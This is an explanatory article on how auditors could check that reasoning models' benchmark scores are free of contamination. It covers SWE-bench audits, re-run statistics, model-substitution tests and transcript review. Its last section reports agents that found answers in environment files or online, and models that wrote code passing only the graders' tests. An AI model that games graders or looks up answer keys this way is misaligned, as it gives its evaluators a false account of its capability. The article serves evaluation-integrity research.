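# How independent auditors could certify that a reasoning model's benchmark score is free of contamination

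## What a benchmark score claims and how contamination makes it false

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions or bugs in real software, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Public leaderboards rank models by these scores, or by the votes of users who have compared answers. Developers also publish their own scores, typically in a table on the day they release a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, for example, its table listed scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark of 82.7% for GPT-5.5, 69.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 68.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

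*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Yet outsiders often cannot check a reported score. The GPT-5.5 table also listed 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a coding test whose tasks OpenAI has not described, and gave no results for other companies' models.

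Many of the scores that developers now advertise belong to reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Like other language models, they first learn to predict a vast quantity of text, mostly from the web (pretraining). They gain most of their skill at hard problems in two further stages. In fine-tuning, they learn to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. A benchmark with an answer key is ready-made material for both stages, which is a large part of why test questions are hard to keep out of training.

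### Five claims in one number

A developer who reports "80% on benchmark X" is making five claims at once.

1. This model took the test. The version that earned the score is the version customers can use, at the same reasoning effort.
2. This was the test. The developer ran the whole published task set and graded it properly. Grading goes wrong more often than one might think: Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, found that a widely used evaluation library gave the reference solutions of the mathematics benchmark MATH a score of only about 70%.
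3. These were the conditions. The software around the model (its harness) supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits, and all of them can move the score. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs every model in one uniform set-up for this reason, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.
4. The model had no prior exposure to the questions or answers.
5. The number is not the best of many tries, with the others left out.

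No auditing procedure covers all five. Re-running the test can check the model, the test and the conditions, but a model that memorized the answers in training will produce the same inflated score again. Using new questions removes most of the concern about prior exposure, but it gives a different score from the one the developer reported. Secure hardware can tie a result to a particular piece of software, but it can't show how that software acquired its knowledge. Inspecting the training data addresses only prior exposure, and leaderboard rules mostly address developers picking their best try.

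Prior exposure is the most awkward of the five because the developer holds the evidence, and developers already look for it. Ganhotra points to an asterisked note in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on one coding benchmark, and to a similar footnote from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still published the headline score.

### How test answers reach a model

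A benchmark score is contaminated when it is inflated because test tasks, answers or close variants were in the training data, or because the model could find them during the test. This definition requires inflation as well as exposure, since a model may gain nothing from having been exposed to a question.

The simplest route to contamination is a verbatim copy of the test in web text. Benchmark makers publish their files, and web crawlers collect them. A practitioner's essay, *The benchmark leak* (2026), lists less obvious sources, such as notebooks that reproduce a paper's results with the test set embedded in them, and blog posts that quote the questions a model got wrong. Some benchmark makers put a canary string in their files, a unique marker that lets developers find and filter them out, but according to the essay most filtering pipelines never look for it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought*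 (2026) reports signs of copying in four small open models, with contamination scores on MATH between 26.3% and 70.8%, against about 14.8% for an older comparison model. The signal fell to zero on a version of GSM8K, another mathematics benchmark, that kept the wording but redefined the arithmetic operators.

Reworded or translated questions are harder to catch than exact copies because filters mostly search for matching strings of words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study this problem, which they call "soft contamination", and start from the premise that a contaminated model's score is a biased estimate of how it would do on unfamiliar problems.

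Synthetic data can contain test items without anyone intending it. Developers now have models write training problems for other models. If the model writing the problems is shown benchmark questions as examples, or has memorized them, some of its problems will be benchmark questions with the names and numbers changed.

Reinforcement learning is another possible source of contamination. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that popular coding benchmarks have the same format as training environments for coding agents, a software container plus a set of tests. A developer could therefore train a model directly on the test tasks. The reference solution need not appear in the training data, because the model can try until the grader accepts its answer and learn from that. An auditor who searched the training text for the solution would not find it.

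Finally, contamination can occur during the test itself. A model with access to the web or a file system can look up the answer, for instance by copying a bug fix from a project's history. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research agents, observes that this test-time contamination inflates scores even on benchmarks that were clean when they were built.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and stopped endorsing eighteen months later. It derives from SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. To build each task, SWE-bench's makers took a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, along with the code change that resolved it. They then restored the code to its state before the change. A model receives the issue text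 and the old code and must write its own change.

Two sets of tests grade the result. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, to catch changes that break something else. The model never sees either set, and it gets credit only if every test passes. The human-written fix is the reference solution, or "gold patch".

Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. The screening did not address models' exposure to the tasks. Each task's issue, the discussion below it and often the exact fix were already public. Datacurve, a rival benchmark maker covered by VentureBeat, argues that frontier models have therefore seen them in training. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers decent support for that argument. It examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and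 found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public dataset of training code. More than half of the benchmark fixes were still present in the projects' current code.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best reported score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any flaw that an engineer reported.

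They found that 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring a detail of the original fix that the task never mentioned. For example, the tests for one pylint task import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the issue, so a programmer who solves the problem perfectly but picks another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad, checking for behavior that nobody had asked for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

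The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors chose because a strong model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, an honest solver could score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and placed its introduction around Django 4.1 or 4.2, which matches the project's release notes. Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on this benchmark, more than the previous six months' progress. Some of those points may not come from contamination, since models can sometimes guess a name from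 a project's habits, and a human Django expert might also remember what was new in version 4.1. It is therefore hard to tell here whether a model knew the answer or knew the subject.

OpenAI then tested directly for memorized material. For every task in the benchmark, it had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions and build on earlier replies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the questioned model had revealed. For every strong case, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not itself given away the answer, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

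All three models produced memorized material. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 gave the method and the exact condition that the real fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's inline comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone.

This is convincing evidence that the answers had reached all three companies' training data, but a much weaker measurement of contamination. OpenAI published striking examples but didn't count how many of the 500 tasks leaked from each model. It also didn't probe reasoning models, whose scores mattered most. And a model that recites a fix under persistent questioning may not have used it during the test. Other researchers have found similar signs of contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models recalled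 file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files outside the benchmark.

### Why a flawed test rewards memory

The two faults that OpenAI found, bad tests and leaked answers, make each other worse. Suppose a model with no exposure passes a task with probability p, and a model that has memorized the fix passes almost every time. Memorization then raises the chance of passing by about 1 − p. This gain is about 0.1 on a fair task that a strong model passes nine times in ten without exposure, but nearly 1 on a task that requires an unguessable function name, because p is close to zero.

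As models get better, they all pass the fair tasks, and only the flawed ones still separate them. Scores at the top of the leaderboard therefore increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model was trained on, as OpenAI also concluded.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) used 35 published runs to measure how much unstated names matter on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Where a group of tests depended on a name or path that the task never gave and nobody could infer, agents failed 80.6% of the time, against 48.4% for comparable groups without the problem. These tests favored agents that reproduced the original project's names, but the ranking of agents held up when Ding removed these tests, so their effect was to shift scores within projects. Flawed tests reward memory, but they do not show that any particular top-ranked agent owed its position to it.

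### The replacement lasted five months

In the February post, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had also probed it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model had produced a complete gold patch word for word.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, of a benchmark on which the pass rate of frontier models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged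 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%.

The faults again included narrow and wide tests, and some task descriptions pointed to the wrong behavior. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space and the hidden test required two. The audit also found tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The broken tasks therefore pushed some scores down and others up, and nobody can work out the correct scores from the published totals.

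The 80.3% score looks odd beside the engineers' 34.1%. Subtracting the 9.4% where the tests were too lenient leaves about a quarter of the benchmark where a correct solution could fail. If an honest solver failed all of those tasks, its score could not exceed about 75%. The gap between 75% and 80.3% does not measure memorization, however, because some of those tasks could surely be passed by luck or good guesswork, and some models had copied fixes from project histories. The July audit examined the quality of the tasks and did not try to measure exposure.

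OpenAI named no successor this time and asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduced one in November, with 100 tasks written by practicing engineers. Pigott kept 76 of them unpublished to limit contamination. The best model scored 67.3%.

Scale AI repaired the old benchmark with the AI company Reflection AI. In October, Dan and colleagues reported that they had fixed or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, well above OpenAI's estimate, though for 223 of those the only task-specific change was to the grading files. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain. The new version also cuts the model off from the internet during the test and grades each of the model's fixes in a fresh container. These changes address several ways of cheating during the test, but they cannot remove what a model learned in training,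 and the reference solutions are still the same public ones.

### How much contamination inflates a score

Measuring the effect properly requires contaminating a model on purpose and comparing it with a clean one. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with MATH, a set of competition problems with written solutions. They trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. The models were small, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model then wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

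Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of the clean models. At around 100 copies they rose sharply, and at 316 they were nearly perfect. The picture is quite different if one looks at the loss, which measures how surprised a model is by the reference solutions. The researchers fitted the usual scaling law,

L(C) = E + C₀ / C^α,

where C is the amount of computing used in training and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. For almost all the model sizes, a single copy of the test set was enough to bring the loss below the E of clean training. By this estimate, one copy bought something that no amount of honest computing could. It still hardly moved the score. An auditor who finds evidence of exposure has therefore not yet found inflation.

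Memorized solutions were easily disrupted. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of 40. Long solutions were much harder to reproduce than short ones, since one wrong word can keep the model from reproducing the rest. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination.

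It is uncertain how far this carries over to a frontier model. The largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (word fragments), of which 100 copies of MATH make up roughly 2%. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, the same 100 copies would be about 0.0014%. *The Contamination Paradox*, an earlier workshop paper by Schaeffer and others, argues that the effect of leakage depends on this proportion and on the size of the model, which is why it can be large in one experiment and negligible in another. For a frontier model, the two factors have opposite effects, because the leaked share of the training data is tiny but the model's capacity to memorize is enormous. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their thresholds may shift with scale.

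Fine-tuning is different because the datasets are small, so a few copies of test items can have a large effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two 7-billion-parameter models. One was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean worked solutions, and the other on 10,000 clean solutions plus three copies each of six benchmarks, which made up more than a quarter of its training set. The clean model's average score was 42.5%, and the contaminated model's was 53.3%. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the scores were 21.7% and 40%, while on one of the six benchmarks there was no difference. A clean model trained on 1.2 million solutions, 80 times as many as the first, had a higher average than either, at 61.2%.

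Wu and colleagues provide the closest thing to an estimate for SWE-bench Verified. They identified the tasks each model had probably seen in training and removed them from the results of the top ten leaderboard entries. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, success rates fell by more than 20% of their original value. Part of that drop may have a cause other than contamination, since the remaining tasks were largely those whose fixes had later vanished from the code, and these may be harder. The drop also shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign that newer models generalize better. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that recent gains on the benchmark mostly reflect exposure to it. Both could be true if memorization now matters mainly on the flawed tasks, but checking this would require per-task results, and OpenAI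 has not published its labels.

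## Independent re-running of a reported score

The most direct way to check a reported score is for someone else to run the same test and compare the scores. Few developers publish results from such outside checks. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, the developer had copied some or all of the competing models' scores from elsewhere.

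Besides checking the model, the test and the conditions, a re-run with enough repetition can show that a published score was a lucky draw.

### The procedure

Small differences in set-up can move a score by several points, so the auditor needs the developer's exact settings before starting.

1. **Fix the model version.** The auditor records the dated version and the company hosting it. The research organization Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and got different scores for every model, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes. Some hosts cut answers short. On another, the reasoning setting never took effect, so OpenAI's gpt-oss scored the same at low, medium and high effort.
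2. **Fix the harness and tools.** On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15.
3. **Fix the reasoning setting and the token budget.**
4. **Fix the number of attempts** and the rule for combining them into one score.
5. **Fix the task list and the scoring code.** OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. Strict scoring can also distort results. Epoch AI recorded 13% for one small model on four-choice questions, where guessing would earn 25%, because it gave no credit for answers in the wrong format.
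6. **Run the test, and separate breakdowns from wrong answers.** Anthropic found that as many as 6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks were failing on its own servers because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.
7. **Compare the two scores** with a statistical test chosen in advance.
8. **Publish the logs**, meaning every prompt, answer and grade, so that others can check the work.

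The last step conflicts with keeping test questions out of training data. Epoch publishes logs for most of its own runs but puts them behind a CAPTCHA to keep web crawlers out. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows only the logs for ten public questions.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what a report on such a test should contain. Evaluators should state what claim the evaluation supports, what the tasks involve, and which model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards they tested. They should give the budget in turns, tokens, retries, time and money, and explain how they tried to draw out the model's best performance. They should also describe their checks for contamination and other distortions, and how any confirmed cases affected the score.

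The guidance covers claims about what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, and how well its safeguards hold up. Verifying a developer's published score is a different task, which requires the auditor to use the developer's own harness, even if a better one exists or rivals use another. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a sensible compromise, in which an outside auditor runs both the company's set-up and a standard one and reports both scores.

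Current practice is a long way from this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 202 of 213 published GPT-5 results omitted the temperature, the output limit or both. Official guidance is also at an early stage. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover how to interpret results or the particular problems of testing agents.

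### Why the token budget matters

A reasoning model usually solves more problems when it is allowed to write more. OpenAI's guidance cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which models worked through a simulated cyberattack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor who tests a model at 10 million tokens could therefore get a much lower score than a developer who tested it at 100 million, even if both report their results honestly.

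The effect also appears outside cyberattacks. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Long tasks need the most tokens, so a tight budget cuts them off first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a low limit can shrink the measured gap between a new model and an old one. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, extra tokens made little difference.

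To re-run a reported score, the auditor has to know how the developer divided the token budget as well as how large it was. A model can use 10 million tokens on one long attempt, in which it finds and fixes its mistakes, or on ten short ones.

Large token budgets also make re-runs expensive. Running 500 coding tasks 16 times at 10 million tokens per task would use 80 billion tokens, which would cost $80,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Sixteen runs of 198 science questions at 10,000 tokens an answer would cost about $32 at the same price. Auditors can therefore afford to repeat question-and-answer tests many times, while agent benchmarks tend to get only a few runs.

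### How far apart two honest runs can be

Models generate text with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces the resulting sampling error.

The choice of questions introduces another error. The model might have scored slightly higher or lower on a different set of 30 competition problems, and repeating the original 30 cannot remove that uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". The trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarizes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as an estimate for the wider population of similar questions.

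Only sampling error matters for a re-run, because the developer and the auditor use the same questions. If the model solves question i with probability pᵢ, the standard error of its average score over n questions and k runs is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (n√k).

Suppose a benchmark has 30 questions. A model always solves 20 of them and solves each of the other 10 half the time, so its average score is 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. Only those 10 questions add variance, 0.25 each, so the standard deviation of a single run is √2.5, or about 1.6 questions. That is about 5.3 percentage points, and averaging 16 runs reduces it to about 1.3.

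The error from the choice of questions is about 4.3 points in this example, however many times the auditor runs the test. An auditor who included this error would set the margin more than three times too wide and could miss real discrepancies.

The developer's score has sampling error too. If the developer ran the test once and the auditor ran it 16 times, the two scores would have to differ by about 10.6 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. About one run in 18 would give this model 28 or more correct answers, so a developer could publish a lucky 93.3% and pass the audit. If both sides had averaged 16 runs, a gap of 3.7 points would be significant. Publishing the number of runs is therefore easy and greatly affects what an audit can detect.

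*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured this variation by running nine small reasoning models 20 times each with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). Scores on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but the standard deviation on 30 independent questions can't exceed about 9 points, so the largest figures are probably the gaps between high and low scores. Either way, a single run on such a short test is close to useless for comparing similar models, and the researchers recommend at least ten runs.

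Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters produced gaps of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over several seeds. Chance could explain perhaps half of the 8-point gap, but a gap that large still makes it hard to reproduce a score exactly.

When the researchers re-ran published models under uniform conditions, many claimed improvements disappeared. OpenRS's developers had reported that reinforcement learning raised their models' scores on several mathematics benchmarks by 10 to 15%. The re-run showed no statistically significant improvement over the model they had started from.

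### One attempt, many attempts, or the best attempt

The rule for combining attempts can matter more than any of these settings. The same imaginary model could produce all of the following scores on the same 30 questions:

| What the developer reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of single attempts (pass@1) | 83.3% |
| Highest of 16 complete runs, on average | about 92% |
| Credit if any of 4 attempts is correct (pass@4) | 97.9% |
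| Majority vote over many attempts | close to 100% |

A majority vote takes the model's most common answer to each question. If the model's wrong answers are scattered, the vote picks the right answer even on the ten questions the model solves only half the time. This is a legitimate way to use a model, since it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it takes many times as much compute as one attempt.

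Best-of-k scores such as pass@4 depend on a way to pick out the correct attempt. The answer key does this during a benchmark, but a customer needs another reliable way to check answers, such as a good set of software tests, to get the same benefit. Reporting the highest score from 16 runs has no such justification, because it merely selects for luck.

An auditor can reproduce any of the first three numbers, or the vote, by applying the rule used to calculate it, but will have trouble if the developer publishes a number without naming the rule. The commercial testing firm Artificial Analysis generally uses pass@1 and averages the results when it runs a test more than once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

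### What re-runs have found

Epoch's comparison of developers' scores with independent ones is the most systematic so far. It covers one leading model from each of eight developers, scored on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Reported | Epoch's re-run | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 0.60 |
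| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 0.32 |

For each model, Epoch AI took the difference between the reported score and its own, divided it by the standard error of its own score (2 to 3.2 points), and calculated how often chance would produce a difference that large. No difference was close to statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

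The test is weaker than it looks because Epoch's stated error includes error from the choice of questions, which is irrelevant when both sides use the same ones. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA, which would leave a run-to-run error of at most about 0.6 points for GPT-5. Most of the 2.2 points Epoch states for that model must therefore come from the choice of questions. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 points is more than three times the largest run-to-run error Epoch's average could have after 16 runs. The gap might still be chance if Meta ran the benchmark only once, but Epoch's comparison does not include how many runs each developer did.

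Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch's, and the average excess across all seven is about 1.1 points. This excludes Mistral, which had not reported a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. These small differences are good evidence against large misstatements on this benchmark, but they don't rule out small ones.

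Testing one model per developer also gives an incomplete picture. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, partly because companies often don't report the prompt and temperature.

Coding benchmarks show larger gaps. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's harness, against the 76.3% that OpenAI had reported. A difference of 8 points on about 500 tasks is too large to attribute to chance. The blog attributes it to the harness, which is plausible because the choice of harness strongly affects scores on this benchmark. Auditors can also get their own set-up wrong. The change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch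 upgraded its harness, environments and token limits.

Independent evaluators disagree with each other, too. *Evaluation Cards* lists GPT-5 scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 of 98.9% from Artificial Analysis and 84.7% from LLM Stats. With 500 questions, sampling error cannot account for a 14-point gap. How much an auditor can rely on an outside score therefore depends on how well the evaluator describes the way it was obtained.

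Artificial Analysis now publishes a detailed description of how it runs benchmarks. Its November 2026 methodology sets a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another, and lets models write as much as their developers allow. The firm retries a failed request up to 30 times, and staff then review any question that still fails. But it runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 only three times, which leaves a sampling error of up to 3.6 points. A developer's score could therefore differ from the firm's by several points even if neither did anything wrong.

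### The o3 score on FrontierMath

According to Crouse, in *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems it had commissioned and owns. When the company released o3 the following April, Epoch, which administers the benchmark, tested it and got about 10%. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025) reported that two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and o3-mini, had scored higher.

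One explanation Epoch offered was that the problems had changed, since OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. That can explain only part of the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means the released model solved about 29. Even if the later set contained all 180 earlier problems and all 29 solved problems were among them, the model would have scored only 16% on the earlier set.

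The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release. The foundation said the public version "is a different model" and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's announced score may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but customers could not buy that system. Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry raised the same problem that month.

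### Checking which model is answering

Auditors usually reach a closed model through an API, an interface that sends prompts to a company's servers and returns the answers. They see the model's name but can't inspect the model itself, so the company could be running a compressed version to save money, or a different model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted reference copy, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. To measure how similar two answers are, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

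(average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

The result should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model. It will be larger if answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. The auditor can see how large a value could arise by chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the result each time.

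In simulations with 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as compression or hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%. It caught every substitution of a different model except among closely related Llama models, where it caught about three-quarters. When run on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, the test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1.

The main obstacle is getting a trusted copy of the model to compare against. Anyone can download Llama, but nobody outside OpenAI has such a copy of GPT-5. An auditor can use earlier answers from the same API to check whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the announced model to begin with. The auditor could also compare the re-run's answers with detailed logs from the developer's original benchmark run, but would have to trust that the logs were genuine. Hardware attestation is meant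 to solve that problem.

Later work shows why auditors should be careful about where they buy access to a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to leading models, whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to probing questions. For 11 of the 24, the tool identified a different model from the one advertised.

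The researchers also tried both methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones had made substitutions. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the services that had made none. The test from Gao and colleagues missed 18.7% and wrongly flagged 4.7%.

Comparing benchmark scores is a poor substitute for either test. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers ran Qwen separately, it scored within 2 points of the real GPT-4o-mini on GPQA but 11 points lower on AIME 2025.

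Even if a model passes both identity tests, its score on a reasoning benchmark may be unreliable. Another reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the fingerprint check and the Gao test on AIME, yet scored 40 points below the official version on AIME 2025. The reseller may have offered the right model but cut its reasoning short. An auditor needs to verify the reasoning setting and output limit as well as the model's identity.

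### Why a contaminated score survives a re-run

Suppose that in the 30-question example, the model memorized five of the 20 questions it always solves during training. Otherwise, it would have solved those five half the time, and its average would have been 75%. The auditor's 16 runs would still give about 83.3%, matching the developer's score. Memorization would also make the score more reproducible, because a remembered answer doesn't vary. The standard deviation of a single run's score would be 5.3 points for the contaminated model and 6.5 for the clean one.

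Hochlehnert and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning. In the re-run, LIMR scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, ten points more than its starting model. On the 2025 problems, LIMR scored 7.8% and the starting model scored 8.7%. This may be because LIMR had been exposed to the 2024 problems, or because its makers chose training settings that happened to work well on them. Repeating only the 2024 test could have confirmed the gain but could not have shown that it failed to carry over to different questions.

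On February 19, 2026, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the SWE-bench maintainers' full run of current models because the scores didn't come from the models' developers. Four days later, OpenAI published its evidence that models had memorized answers from the benchmark's Verified subset. The maintainers' run could rule out misreporting by the developers, but not memorization. Epoch AI is similarly confident that it measured its own scores accurately, but warns that the models may have seen the questions before.

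## Checking whether the model found the answers during the test

Re-running a test also fails to expose a model that looked up the answers, because a model that found the answer key during the developer's test may well find it again during the auditor's and get a matching score. Looking up answers is easier to catch than memorization, though, because it takes actions that the harness can record. An auditor who reads the record can see the search, the page it returned and the answer the model copied from that page.

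### How the answer gets in

Most obviously, a model with web access may search for a phrase from the question and find a copy of the benchmark that includes the answers. On coding tasks, it may find the fix in a newer release of the software or in the project history that came with the code.

Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, can also find answers left in the test environment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that agents had discovered the solution to one of its security challenges in a configuration file that should not have contained it.

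A model can also pass without finding the answer. If the grader only checks that a program passes certain tests, the model can write code that handles only those tests. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, call this "grader gaming" and call finding the answer "solution contamination". They group both under evaluation cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how its makers implemented it. Only solution contamination is contamination in the strict sense, but both inflate the score, and auditors can detect both from the same records.

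"Cheating" is a slightly unfair word for what some of the models did, because CAISI's instructions for one security benchmark did not forbid looking up answers online.

### Reading the transcripts

The auditor starts with the complete transcript of every run. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a transcript contains the task instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. Not every product exposes all this. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), which tests search agents on six medical benchmarks, ran its main experiments on Tongyi Deep Research partly because that agent's searches, page visits and reasoning steps are visible.

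Running 500 tasks 16 times produces 8,000 transcripts, which is too many for people to read, and a small sample can easily miss cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, an auditor who reads 50 transcripts at random has a 60% chance of seeing no cheating. The auditor would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one case.

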